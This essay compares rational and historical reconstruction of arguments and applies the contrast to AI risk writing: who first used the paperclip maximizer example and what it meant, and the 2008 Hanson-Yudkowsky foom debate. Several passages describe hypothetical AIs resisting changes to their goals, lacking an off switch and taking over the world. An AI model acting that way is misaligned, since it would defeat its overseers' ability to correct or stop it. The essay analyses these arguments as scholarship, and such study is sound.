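# Rational and historical reconstruction of AI risk arguments, and the fair attribution of views

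## Two ways to reconstruct an argument

Rational reconstruction and historical reconstruction are two ways of restating someone else's argument. A rational reconstruction puts the argument in its strongest or clearest form, even if that requires premises or concepts its author may never have used. A historical reconstruction works out what the author meant from the text, its date, its audience and the ideas available at the time. Historians of philosophy have argued over the two for decades, mostly about authors long dead. The distinction also applies to the essays, blog posts and books in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and others have argued since the early 2000s that very capable AI could cause a catastrophe. People who debate these arguments often disagree about what someone claimed, as well as about whether it was true.

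Suppose a writer remarked in 2005 that a machine ordered to cure cancer might kill the patients. To judge whether this is a serious worry, a reader will have to add premises the writer never stated, perhaps that the machine takes its orders literally and that nobody can switch it off. Adding these supplied premises is fine if the question is whether the remark can be turned into a good argument. But the reader can't then report that the writer believed in 2005 that nobody could switch the machine off, or that the off switch refutes the writer. That would be a slip, the use of one kind of reconstruction to support a conclusion that only the other kind can support. It would also be a slip to conclude, from the writer having only a hazy idea in 2005 of how the machine might go wrong, that it can't go wrong.

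### From Carnap to Rorty

Beaney (2013), in *Analytic Philosophy and History of Philosophy*, traces the term "rational reconstruction" to Rudolf Carnap, who in 1928 set out to define the concepts of science step by step from a small base in experience. The term originally had nothing to do with interpreting other people. The idea rested on an older German distinction between how a person came to a belief and what justifies it, and Carnap cared about justification. For example, a rational reconstruction of how a botanist identifies a plant lists the characteristics that would justify the identification, even though the botanist recognised the plant at a glance. Carnap later described the result as an imaginary procedure, made of rational steps, that ends up in essentially the same place as the real psychological process. W. V. Quine later asked why anyone should settle for an imaginary procedure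 when psychology could study the real one.

Imre Lakatos applied rational reconstruction to the history of science in 1971, where the route scientists actually took could no longer be ignored. On his account, a theory of scientific rationality picks out an "internal history", the part of the past that it can explain as reasonable. Social context and personal motives belong to an "external history" that explains the rest. Different theories of rationality yield different internal histories, and Lakatos preferred the theory that showed more of actual great science to be rational. He used this test against Karl Popper, who held that science advances by trying to refute bold conjectures. Lakatos complained that Popper either turned awkward findings into crucial experiments or ignored them. The historical record can therefore count against a rational reconstruction, at least when someone offers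 it as an account of what happened.

Philosophers had already been doing something similar with each other's work. Beaney gives the example of Bertrand Russell's 1900 book on Leibniz, in which Russell tried to reconstruct "the system which Leibniz should have written". Russell reduced Leibniz's philosophy to five main premises and derived most of the doctrines from them, along with some contradictions. Ernst Cassirer objected in a review that the conflicting statements might come from different periods of Leibniz's life or respond to different pressures. The objection is a good one, because a contradiction in Russell's system is a flaw in Leibniz's thinking only if Leibniz held all the premises at once.

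Most people now meet the contrast in the form that Richard Rorty, an American philosopher, gave it in *The Historiography of Philosophy* (1984). Rorty observed that rational reconstructors treat the great dead philosophers as colleagues with whom they can exchange views. Their critics accuse them of anachronism, which means describing an old text in concepts that did not exist when its author wrote it, as if the author had used them. Rorty denied that we must choose between forcing Aristotle into today's debates and leaving him in his own century, where his views look a little less silly. He wrote, "We should do both of these things, but do them separately."

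The blog post *Richard Rorty on the Historiography of Philosophy* (2014) reproduces many of the passages in which Rorty explains the purposes of rational and historical reconstruction. Rational reconstructions help living philosophers think through their own problems, while historical reconstructions remind them that those problems are products of history that their ancestors could not see. Historians who ask what Locke would have said to Hobbes, had Hobbes lived longer, should ideally reach a consensus, which a newly discovered manuscript might confirm. Rational reconstructors have no reason to agree, because a follower of Frege and a follower of Heidegger will each re-educate Plato differently before arguing with him. Rorty did not object to this anachronism as long as the people doing it know what they are doing.

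Rorty's advice to do the two separately is hard to follow. In a footnote he concedes that a reader won't know much about what the dead meant before working out how much truth they knew, so interpretation is circular. Beaney concludes that, if so, nobody can do the two separately, and he recommends a "dialectical" reconstruction that moves back and forth between them. But a reader can keep most of what Rorty wanted. Even if understanding a text takes both kinds of thinking, the reader can still say whether each finished claim is about what the author meant or about what would make the argument work.

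Beaney also describes a case in which historical work corrected a rational reconstruction. Michael Dummett's 1973 book presented Gottlob Frege chiefly as a philosopher of language, and Dummett wrote that Frege's logic seemed to have sprung from his brain without outside influence. Hans Sluga and others traced the influences on Frege. Dummett conceded some points, and in his 1991 book on Frege's philosophy of mathematics he paid far more attention to where Frege's ideas came from.

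### Skinner's rule

For historical reconstruction, Rorty borrowed a rule from Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought. According to Skinner (1969), in *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas*, a historian may not say that an agent meant or did something if the agent "could never be brought to accept" that as a correct account of what he meant or did. The rule allows paraphrase, since an author might well accept words other than his own, even if they needed some explaining. It is hard to decide how much explaining to allow. Skinner had in mind the author as he actually was, but Rorty also wanted to ask what an ideally reasonable and educated Aristotle would accept, which is a question for rational reconstruction.

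Skinner illustrates his warning about reading later doctrines into earlier texts with the example of Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century political writer. Marsilius remarked on the executive role of a ruler and the legislative role of the people. Modern readers know the doctrine of the separation of powers, which holds that political freedom requires keeping these roles apart, and scholars debated whether Marsilius held it and even whether he founded it. But the doctrine grew out of a thesis about the fall of the Roman Republic that historians first proposed some two centuries after his death. Marsilius was drawing on a passage in Aristotle's *Politics* that is not about political freedom. Skinner was exasperated that even the scholars who argued against this reading relied on Marsilius's wording. He thought they should have pointed out that Marsilius could not have meant to contribute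 to a debate whose terms did not yet exist.

Historians who make this mistake give both undeserved credit and undeserved blame. They praise Locke for anticipating Berkeley, as if Locke had been working towards a system he had never heard of. They also fault writers for failing to arrive at a doctrine, to which Skinner replies, "Failing presupposes trying." Anyone can still use Marsilius's remarks in a modern argument for the separation of powers, but they can't fairly call the argument his.

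### A difference of purpose

The dispute resumed in 2019, when Christia Mercer, a historian of early modern philosophy, declared that a quiet revolution was over and that contextualists, who read past philosophers in their own setting, had displaced the rational reconstructionists. Her evidence was that reputable scholars in her field now accept what she calls the "getting things right constraint", under which historians should not attribute claims or ideas to a figure without caring whether the figure would recognise them as his or her own. Tóth (2022), in *A Defense of Reconstructivism*, complained that this made reconstructivists look like the Death Eaters of the Harry Potter books, a shadowy group with rumoured sympathisers but no one willing to support it openly. A special issue of a Hungarian journal then openly defended reconstructivism.

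The most useful contribution is a reply to that issue, Hangai's *What is Rational Reconstruction in the History of Philosophy?* (2023). Hangai agrees with Mercer that there is a real divide and locates it in scholars' aims. Some want to know what a past philosopher thought, while others want ideas and arguments they can use now. Calling this a difference of method is confusing, because either group can use either method. Scholars of the earliest Greek philosophers have mostly scattered remains to work with, so they have to reconstruct arguments to find out what those philosophers held. Many other scholars study a philosopher's cultural setting because they hope it will help with a present-day problem.

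Tad Schmaltz raised a harder problem for Mercer's constraint. A listener sometimes understands what a speaker means better than the speaker does, so the correct interpretation of an old text might use a concept its author lacked. Hangai answers that in ordinary conversation, the speaker can confirm that the listener's better formulation is what he meant. A dead author can't do this, so only the historical evidence is left. Hangai thinks that if the evidence favours the interpretation, it will also show that the author had the concept, at least in a rough form.

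That last step seems too quick. Rorty points out that we naturally say Columbus discovered America, though he did not know he had. The description is true of what he did, but it isn't evidence of what he had in mind. Similarly, a later concept may fit an old argument very well even if the argument's author never had a rough version of it. But Hangai's main point still holds, and it gives a practical test, which is to ask what the interpreter wants an interpretation for before asking whether it is good.

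Mercer distinguishes the constraint from Skinner's rule by referring to an author's "claims and ideas" instead of intentions. Georgescu (2025), in *What's Wrong with Getting Things Right*, objects that a reader can't know what someone claimed without knowing what they were doing in saying it, since the same sentence may be a forecast, a joke or a thought experiment. Georgescu would abandon Skinner's rule too, but one can accept the point about intentions without going that far.

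### Kripke's Wittgenstein

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) shows what it looks like when a reconstructor says openly what he is doing. Kripke asks what makes it true that a person who has always used the word "plus" meant addition by it. Suppose she has never added numbers as large as 57. Now define another operation, "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise x quus y = 5.

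Every sum she did before today fits quus as well as plus. Today she works out 68 plus 57 and answers 125. Kripke's imaginary sceptic asks what fact about her makes 125 the right answer, given what she meant in the past, and 5 the wrong one. He goes through her past behaviour, her dispositions and her inner experiences, and finds no such fact. The "sceptical solution" is to stop looking for one and hold that people are entitled to say she means addition so long as her answers agree with those of her community.

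Kripke was careful not to claim that Wittgenstein thought this. He offered "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke, as it presented a problem for him", a phrase that commentators often repeat, including in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*. He doubted whether Wittgenstein would have approved. Most commentators find the paradox in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, but few think that he held the sceptical solution. Some, including John McDowell, point out that Wittgenstein states the paradox and calls it a misunderstanding in the next paragraph.

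Philosophers dealt with this by inventing an author, "Kripkenstein", whom PhilPapers' *Kripkenstein on Meaning* lists as a fictional character holding the views set out in Kripke's book. McDowell's point about the next paragraph counts heavily against attributing the whole argument to Wittgenstein, but it does not by itself explain what makes 125 the right answer. Someone who found the missing fact about addition would have answered Kripkenstein, and Wittgenstein might welcome that answer. Philosophers have disagreed for more than forty years about what Wittgenstein meant, but they can work on the puzzle about meaning without settling that.

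### Charity

Readers who defend a generous interpretation usually appeal to the principle of charity, the rule that one should prefer the reading that makes the speaker more reasonable. The philosopher Neil Wilson named it in 1959, and Quine and Donald Davidson made it central to their accounts of how anyone understands a foreign speaker. If a translation has the locals constantly asserting obvious falsehoods, it is probably wrong.

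Used this way, charity provides evidence about what a writer meant, and other evidence can outweigh it. Skinner criticized interpreters who assume that a great writer must have been consistent and then explain away every contradiction, when the simplest explanation is that the writer contradicted himself. Locke defended a markedly authoritarian politics early in his career, so a reading that makes him a liberal throughout makes him more consistent but misrepresents his early views.

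Charity is closer to the whole point of rational reconstruction, and no fact about the author limits it. The best version of an argument is worth having no matter who thought of it. Steelmanning applies this idea by answering the best form of an opponent's argument, even if the opponent never gave it. The Ideological Turing Test instead requires stating an opponent's view so that its holders take the statement for one of their own. A reader goes wrong by using charity to find a sensible reading and then citing its good sense as proof that the author intended it.

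### The AI cases

Writers on AI risk use the term "utility function" for a rule that gives every possible outcome a number for how much an agent prefers it. A chess program might give a win 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. When the results of an action are uncertain, the agent multiplies the number for each outcome by its probability, adds up the products and picks the action with the highest total. An even chance of winning or losing is worth as much as a certain draw. Writers sometimes mean a component that engineers put into a machine and sometimes a description of any agent whose choices are consistent enough, so an old sentence about an AI's utility function may be true in one sense and false in the other.

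Outer alignment means giving an AI the right training objective, and inner alignment means getting the AI to adopt that objective as its own goal. Suppose engineers reward a program for reaching the exit of a maze, and in every training maze the exit is green. Outer alignment fails if they should have rewarded something else. Inner alignment fails if the reward was right but the program learned to seek green things. Evan Hubinger and four co-authors coined both terms in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). A reader who finds "inner alignment" in a 2008 essay is therefore applying a concept from eleven years later. The essay's author may have expressed the same worry in other words, but showing this requires evidence from the text. Another recurring term, takeoff, means the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, which may be sudden or gradual.

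Many of the texts in dispute come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. He wrote long series of blog posts before 2010 and founded LessWrong, the forum where much of the debate still happens. Nate Soares led MIRI from 2015 to 2023 and wrote a book on AI risk with Yudkowsky in 2025. Rob Bensinger, who has long worked on MIRI's communications, often explains and defends its positions in public.

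Skinner's rule, that an interpretation must be one the writer "could be brought to accept", can be tested directly when the writer is alive. With a medieval writer such as Marsilius, a critic can only imagine whether he would accept it. But a critic can ask Yudkowsky or Soares, who can confirm or reject the reading, as Hangai finds speakers do in ordinary conversation.

A writer's acceptance of a later description of his argument is a less decisive check than it looks. Rorty imagined Locke discovering what he had really been getting at in his *Second Treatise* only after conversations in heaven with Jefferson, Marx and Rawls. An AI writer who comments on his essay fifteen years later has also talked with critics and colleagues, and has seen new technology. He may now accept a description that might have puzzled him when he wrote. He also has a stake in the verdict, since a reader who finds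 foresight in the old essay will trust his new one more. Critics who have announced that he was wrong have a stake too.

The texts can also change. An author can edit a blog post years after publishing it, or add a note accusing a critic of anachronism, so a quotation's value as evidence depends on the date of the copy it came from. But many of the old posts also have something historians of philosophy might envy, which is a record of comments readers left within days and the author's replies. Those replies show which descriptions of his meaning he was willing to accept at the time.

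## What the paperclip example was meant to show

In the best-known story about AI risk, a machine whose only goal is paperclips, usually called the paperclip maximizer, wrecks the world to make them. The two earliest known texts that use the example, both from 2003, devote only a few sentences to it. Yudkowsky, who wrote one of them, has since complained that most people misunderstand the example.

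### The two texts from 2003

In a message to the Extropians mailing list on 11 March 2003, Yudkowsky wrote that he would be less disturbed if he expected hostile AIs to have any of the qualities under discussion. He instead expected "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this seems stupid to us only because we judge it with our full moral equipment. He didn't say who had built the AI, what they had wanted from it or how it came to want paperclips. Nothing in the remark suggests that he meant anything other than ordinary paperclips.

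That summer, Bostrom used paperclips as an example twice in a conference paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The first use is in a list of ways a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, would differ from other technologies. One difference is that a superintelligence need not have humanlike motives. Its only goal could be something arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Bostrom returned to the example when discussing what could go wrong. Well-meaning programmers might make "a big mistake in designing its goal system", and the resulting superintelligence might turn the earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

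Bostrom doesn't say what the mistake is. The programmers may have written down the wrong goal, or they may have wanted something sensible and built a system that ended up with a different goal. LessWrong users who compare the two texts tend to classify Bostrom's example as a failure of outer alignment (the wrong training objective) and Yudkowsky's as a failure of inner alignment (the AI adopts some other goal). But nobody in Bostrom's paper asks for paperclips. The rest of the paper somewhat supports the outer reading, since he recommends building a superintelligence with an explicit top goal and warns us to be careful what we wish for, though that warning comes right after a different example, in which the AI creates a false utopia that we might now judge desirable.

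### Yudkowsky's later account

In 2018 the podcast host Sam Harris asked Yudkowsky whether the thought experiment came from Bostrom. In MIRI's transcript, *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), Yudkowsky answered that as far as he knew it was his own, but added, "It could still be Bostrom." Someone had searched a mailing list's archives for him, and he said that if the idea originated there, he was the first to say "paperclips".

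Yudkowsky remembered replying to someone who thought that humans shouldn't constrain minds smarter than their own, because such minds would create something worthwhile. He worried that an AI would instead end up with a "randomly rolled" utility function, maximized by a tiny molecular shape that looked like a paperclip. As the story spread, it became one about the AI in a paperclip factory taking over the universe. He objected that the first general AI would come from a research lab dedicated to building one, whose staff wouldn't be foolish enough to tell it to make paperclips. He expected the AI to pursue something arbitrary because they would find it technically difficult to give it any particular goal and make it keep that goal.

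The shapes are tiny because small things use less material. Suppose the AI's goal counts every object of the right shape equally, whatever its size. From a mass M it can make M/m objects of mass m, so it does best with the smallest object that still counts. An office paperclip weighs about a gram. A paperclip shape made of a thousand carbon atoms would weigh about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ grams, so a gram of carbon would make about 5 × 10¹⁹ of them.

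In October 2022 Yudkowsky complained again on Twitter, this time bringing in inner alignment, and called the usual lesson "false and not valuable". No77e's LessWrong post *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* (2023) asked in response why so many introductions to AI risk use the example if it is wrong. A commenter wondered why Yudkowsky had waited a decade to object, but he had already done so in the Harris interview four years before the tweets, though that was still fifteen years after the first message.

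### The renamed wiki entry

LessWrong's older wiki entry, *Paperclip maximizer*, said that Bostrom first described the idea in 2003 and did not mention any misunderstanding. By April 2023 Raymond Arnold, who helps run the site, had renamed the entry "squiggle maximizer" and added a historical note. According to the note, many people thought the example was about an AI told to make paperclips, which would be an outer alignment failure. The note says the example was meant to show an inner alignment failure, in which humans give the AI some other goal but its internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to us.

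Arnold changed the credit twice, according to the edit history of *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, the copy of the entry on the Alignment Forum, a sister site. He first replaced Bostrom with conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom "circa 2003", and then replaced those with Yudkowsky's mailing-list message. In the second edit he also changed the note, which had presented the original lesson as fact and now attributes it with the words "Yudkowsky has since stated". This was an improvement, because Arnold would have needed evidence from 2003 to support the first wording, while the second needs only Yudkowsky's later statements.

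Much of LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* still fits the old name better. The AI it describes still turns the earth and then space into "paperclip manufacturing facilities". That phrase is Bostrom's, and it appears a few lines after the entry credits the idea to Yudkowsky. The similar thought experiments on the page include an AI that eliminates cancer by vaporising everyone. A person might well have chosen that goal, and the harm comes from the AI achieving it.

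### Who used it first

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the most detailed chronology of the example. A LessWrong user asked Claude to research the question and posted the result on the forum. A commenter in No77e's thread had already given the date of Yudkowsky's message, so the date does not depend on Claude. Claude is also right that Bostrom credits nobody for the paperclips.

The dates for Bostrom's paper are less certain. Citing a library catalogue, Claude placed the conference in Baden-Baden from 28 July to 2 August 2003. It concluded from saved copies of Bostrom's homepage that the paper appeared online around 5 August. Nothing in the paper confirms or contradicts these details. Claude also suggested that Bostrom might have written the paper in late 2002. He may have had a draft by then, but the finished paper cites a work that he dates to 2003, so he was probably still revising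 it that year.

Claude's chronology wrongly says that Yudkowsky claimed in the Harris interview to have thought of the paperclip example first. It quotes him but leaves out his qualification, "It could still be Bostrom."

Yudkowsky therefore has the earliest known public use, by nearly five months if the August date is right. But Bostrom must have written the paper some time before presenting it, so the order of publication does not show who thought of the example first. Bostrom cites Yudkowsky in the paper for an experiment on whether an AI could talk its way out of confinement and for a work on friendly AI, so he could easily have cited him for the paperclip example too. The missing citation is weak evidence that he did not knowingly take the example from Yudkowsky, since a writer might not think a passing remark about paperclips needed one.

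Yudkowsky believes he wrote an earlier message that mentioned the tiny molecules. According to the chronology, he offered $200 in February 2023 to anyone who could find it, and there is no public sign that anyone has claimed the money. Claude searched the Extropians archive and the 21,302 messages of SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky founded, and reported finding no mention of paperclips before March 2003.

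That counts against an earlier public message, but the archives may be incomplete. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post introducing a searchable copy, puts the original archive at about 130,000 messages over roughly eight years. A former member of the list comments there that the successor list's archive starts about a year and a half after the old one stops. The message Yudkowsky remembers would not fall in that gap, because the gap begins after the March 2003 message, which is in the old archive. There could be other, unnoticed gaps, and a public list's archive would not contain a private email or a conversation.

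Claude also thought the evidence was consistent with independent invention, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky used paperclips to illustrate different failures. It is, but independent invention seems unlikely. Both men belonged to the Extropians list, and they picked the same odd object within months of each other. People often borrow an example and change its point. One of them probably got it from the other, perhaps in an unrecorded conversation, but the surviving evidence doesn't show who borrowed from whom.

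### What each author meant

Both 2003 texts make the point that a very intelligent machine could have a goal we find worthless. Bostrom later called a general version of this the orthogonality thesis, the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. The later dispute is over how the machine got its goal. Yudkowsky's message does not discuss this, and Bostrom's paper covers it in one vague phrase about a mistake.

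Part of Yudkowsky's 2018 account fits his March 2003 message well. In 2018 he remembered arguing with someone who trusted smarter minds to make something worthwhile, and in the message he was explaining why a goal that looks stupid to us need not look stupid to an AI. Nothing in the message supports the rest of his account, in which the AI's goal comes out at random and tiny molecules satisfy it best. He wrote of "manufacturing" paperclips, a natural word for making ordinary ones.

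The older wiki entry quotes Yudkowsky writing in 2008 about an AI "tiling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces" because its goal is to increase the number of smiles. He clearly had the idea of a goal best met by tiny objects ten years before he spoke to Harris. That makes his account more believable, though it doesn't show that he had the idea in 2003 or was expressing it then. He also adds detail when he retells the story. In one version the AI consists of neural networks trained with TensorFlow, which Google released in 2015, so that detail at least can't be part of what he meant in 2003.

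"Inner alignment" is also a poor summary of Yudkowsky's own later explanations. An entry on Arbital, a website for which he wrote many articles on alignment, described two typical ways to get a paperclip maximizer. In one, the AI fails to preserve the utility function its makers intended. In the other, the makers badly specify the rule by which it learns values, which most people would call an outer alignment failure.

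Yudkowsky has also used literal paperclips. In *Paperclip maximizer*, another Arbital entry, he defines an agent whose utility depends on the number of paperclips and how many seconds each one lasts, so that ten paperclips lasting a minute are worth as much as one lasting ten minutes. He uses the example to explain why such an agent would seek matter and energy, and why it would keep its goal, since changing it would lead to fewer paperclips. He doesn't discuss where the goal came from. Soon after complaining about the factory story to Harris, he made another argument that works with ordinary paperclips. He asked listeners to imagine a visitor from another dimension offering a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip. He argued that our civilisation could make a great many without forgetting to grow food, and that an AI that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be just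 as competent.

In 2003, Yudkowsky probably used the paperclip example to make the general point about intelligence and goals. He may already have had a view about how an AI would acquire such a goal, but without the missing message nobody can show that he was using the example to express it.

It is also unfair to say that most readers misunderstood him, since few of them can have seen the mailing-list message. In Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the AI manages a factory, and its final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* quotes his description of the AI converting the Earth and then the observable universe into paperclips, and traces the online game *Universal Paperclips* to that description. Readers of the book who concluded that the AI had been given a terrible goal understood Bostrom correctly.

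### Which version makes the better argument

In the crudest version, someone tells an AI to make paperclips and it makes far too many. A commenter in No77e's thread objected that nobody will build such a machine, and that people who rightly dismiss the story may then dismiss AI risk in general. Another commenter preferred to say that an AI which does exactly what it is told will exploit any imprecision in the instructions. For example, developers might make the more believable mistake of telling it to maximize happiness, and get something that satisfies their definition of happiness but nothing else they care about.

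In the squiggle version, the developers aim for something useful, but training is an imprecise way to convey a goal and the AI ends up with a different one. This makes it the best reply to someone who thinks the solution is to give the AI sensible instructions. It also needs more supplied premises, because its defender has to explain why training would produce a goal so different from the intended one, and why the AI would pursue that goal without limit. One reader of the wiki entry had never seen an argument that squiggles were a more likely outcome than paperclips or anything else. Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that squiggles are only an example of something worthless, but they still need a reason to expect a worthless result.

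Another commenter's objection applies to both versions. A machine that only maximizes has no goal of avoiding harm or of shutting down when told, so its designers have in effect left out the off switch. In the crude story, they were careless. In the squiggle version, they may have tried to train the AI to accept shutdown and failed, but that failure needs explaining too. Bostrom's point that the AI would resist having its goal changed later isn't enough to explain it.

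The squiggle version seems the stronger argument overall, provided its defenders can support the extra premises. It does not follow that Yudkowsky had this version in mind in 2003. A critic would also be wrong to reject the argument because squiggles don't appear in the March message.

### The meaning of the phrase now

Several readers of the wiki entry objected to the new name. A literal paperclip maximizer, as people usually understand it, is not a kind of squiggle maximizer, so the change replaced one idea with another. One reader said that the two ideas' common origin was "just etymology" and that nobody had the right to decide what "paperclip maximizer" means now because of it. Another complained that the change had relabelled old posts. For example, LessWrong now lists a 2011 post called "Ethical dilemmas for paperclip maximizers" under squiggles.

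These readers are right about the name. The computer scientist Venkat Arun opens *Let's make paperclips!* by calling the paperclip maximizer a thought experiment about poorly specified AI, which is the ordinary sense of the phrase. The blog post *the flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment* instead calls Yudkowsky the original creator and the common version "bastardized". But even if the missing message were found and did mention the molecules, Arun's usage would still be correct. LessWrong could have kept the paperclip entry, with Bostrom's texts as its main sources, and written a second entry for squiggles.

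## Critics who put their reading of Yudkowsky to him directly

Yudkowsky complained about the paperclip story fifteen years after he first told it. In 2008 and 2021, by contrast, he debated critics who told him what they took his arguments to be, and he could answer within days or even minutes. His answers settled some questions about what he meant. But later accounts of the 2008 debate left out several of his corrections, and one correction he made in 2021 is only loosely consistent with what he wrote in 2008.

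### The debate with Robin Hanson

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, about whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, which they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the posts with both men's comments and a summary by Kaj Sotala. According to Sotala, Hanson thought there was less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky thought the chance was over 10%.

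Yudkowsky relied heavily on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the abilities it uses to make further improvements. Sotala explains the idea with a bond. An investor who spends the interest every year earns the same amount each time, but one who reinvests it earns interest on a growing sum. Yudkowsky also offered a simple model of researchers who run on the computers they design, so that faster computers make faster researchers. If computing power y would otherwise grow as eᵗ, he wrote, then naively it now follows

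dy/dt = eʸ, which gives y = −ln(C − t).

Here C is a constant, and y goes to infinity as time t approaches C. Hanson objected that dozens of factors affect growth, and that anyone who picks two and ignores the rest can get infinity. Yudkowsky replied that growth needn't reach infinity, only continue for as long as computers would otherwise have kept improving exponentially. Two days later Hanson repeated his objection word for word. His main point, about the missing factors, doesn't depend on growth reaching infinity, but someone who read only the repeated version wouldn't know Yudkowsky had said it needn't.

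Hanson thought that AI would improve mostly by accumulating "content", meaning many small pieces of knowledge that projects can share. If so, no project would get far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky put more weight on "architecture", the basic design of a mind, which a few deep insights might improve enormously.

One early correction was straightforward because it concerned only what Yudkowsky meant by one of his own terms, which he could explain himself. On 16 November Hanson used "unfriendly" for an innovation that lets one competitor dominate the others. Yudkowsky objected that he himself used the word to describe an AI's values and behaviour, and that a mind more powerful than all its rivals could still be friendly. Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence.

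### From "a few weeks" to "a weekend"

On 7 December, in "Wrapping Up", Hanson wrote that his opponent, Yudkowsky, guessed that a single AI could grow within a few weeks, largely by internal means, from weak and unnoticed to strong enough to take over the world. On Hanson's reading, there would be no moment when the AI was visible but still weak enough for others to destroy.

Yudkowsky quoted the "few weeks" the next day and did not reject it. He pointed out that a 2 GHz processor performs about 10¹⁵ sequential operations in a week, and suggested that the claim would sound less shocking in those terms. The day after that, he argued that if an AI fooms at all, it will probably need either fewer than 10¹⁵ operations or more than 10¹⁹, about a century's worth, because the range in between is a narrow target. He called this "a pretty naive version of the timescale story". Still, Hanson had good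 grounds to think Yudkowsky had something like a week in mind.

In "What Core Argument?", on 10 December, Hanson changed "a few weeks" to "roughly a week" and guessed that the AI's capability would have to grow by over twenty orders of magnitude (factors of ten), or sixty doublings. Sixty doublings is closer to eighteen orders of magnitude, but even that would mean doubling every 2.8 hours for a week. Yudkowsky commented that twenty orders of magnitude in a week didn't sound right, unless Hanson meant the very end of the process, after the AI had nanotechnology. He expected that it would take some number of years to push the AI up to a critical point, and that the AI would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before reaching nanotechnology and by more afterwards.

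Hanson explained that he was measuring total capacity to do things, something like economic output. On that measure the world is about ten orders of magnitude bigger than one person, and the AI would presumably start out far less capable than a person. Measuring capability by output may be a reasonable way to estimate what a takeover requires, but Hanson supplied that premise. Yudkowsky had not said that he measured capability this way, so his "two to six" and Hanson's "twenty" may not refer to the same quantity.

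Hanson made a different sort of mistake. Yudkowsky had written that he exhausted himself asking how much of the AI problem comes down to large insights and how much is unavoidable detail. Hanson quoted this, wrote "His answer:", and then quoted a passage on how badly evolution designed the human brain. Yudkowsky replied that the passage had nothing to do with the question, which was just what he happened to be thinking about that day. Both quotations came from the same post, but it was Hanson who presented the second as an answer to the first, so he can't fault it for being a poor answer. Still, Hanson had asked for evidence on this question three days earlier, and Yudkowsky didn't give him any when he corrected the mistake.

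### Positions without reasons

Hanson gave his least sympathetic version of Yudkowsky's view on 9 December in "Two Visions Of Heritage". He described it as a saga in which a team of geniuses builds an AI that remakes the universe according to what the team loves, "a God to rule us all". Yudkowsky commented that this didn't represent his views "even poorly", and Hanson promised to correct any errors Yudkowsky pointed out. Two days later Yudkowsky published "What I Think, If Not Why", a list of his positions. He left out the justifications because he thought the two of them first had to establish what the positions were.

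Yudkowsky wrote that his core argument did not require foom to happen within a week and that a foom lasting two years would still support it. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of". The two-year version of the argument therefore needs a premise about secrecy that the one-week version mostly does not need. Hanson got Yudkowsky to state this premise by taking his correction seriously and asking what followed from it.

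Yudkowsky wrote that programmers should not give an AI their own ideals, however attractive, but should have it work out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. He complained that he had said this over and over. Hanson replied that this was still a preference Yudkowsky wanted to give the AI, and that many people would see the attempt to put such an AI in control as an act of war. Yudkowsky said one might as well call George Washington a tyrant who wanted democracy. Yudkowsky was the authority on what he would program, but not on how everyone else would react, which was part of Hanson's criticism.

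The list also confirmed part of Hanson's reading. Hanson had said that the disagreement came down to how powerful architecture is and how quickly people or machines could find insights into it. Yudkowsky now wrote that intelligence is mostly about architecture, and architecture mostly about deep insights. He gave one example of a deep insight, but admitted that he had not yet said much on the blog about this point, which was the one that mattered most to Hanson. Hanson had complained the day before that there wasn't much of a core argument.

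Yudkowsky misread Hanson too. On 15 December he wrote that Hanson had accused him of trying to take over the world. Hanson replied that he approved of Yudkowsky's work on what to do with such power, and worried only that people who overestimate the chance of a foom will neglect other possible futures. A week earlier, Hanson had pointed out that he expected an economy of emulated human brains to double every week to month, not every six months as Yudkowsky had written. Yudkowsky then corrected his post, so the book includes Hanson's correction without the original error.

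### What reached the later accounts

Sotala's summary is dated January 2013, so he could draw on the whole exchange. The table compares his summary with what the two debaters wrote in December 2008.

| Point | Hanson's account of Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky's own statements | Sotala's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pulls ahead | One AI, largely by internal means | One AI, by improving itself | The same |
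| Time needed | "A few weeks", then "roughly a week" | Perhaps a week, but two years would do | Less than a week or more than a century; also Hanson's "few weeks" |
| Amount of growth | Over twenty orders of magnitude | Two to six before nanotechnology, then more | No figure |
| Chance to stop it | No moment when it is weak but visible | Two years of secrecy is difficult but possible | Hanson's version |
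| Diminishing returns in mind design | None | None up to human level, or for some time after | None up to at least human level |
| The AI's values | What its makers want it to love | Worked out from what humanity would want | Hanson's phrase "robust good values" |

All three men describe a single AI pulling ahead by its own efforts, at a speed people would find startling. They also agree that, in Yudkowsky's view, its makers have to deal with its values in advance. Only Hanson gives the figure of twenty orders of magnitude.

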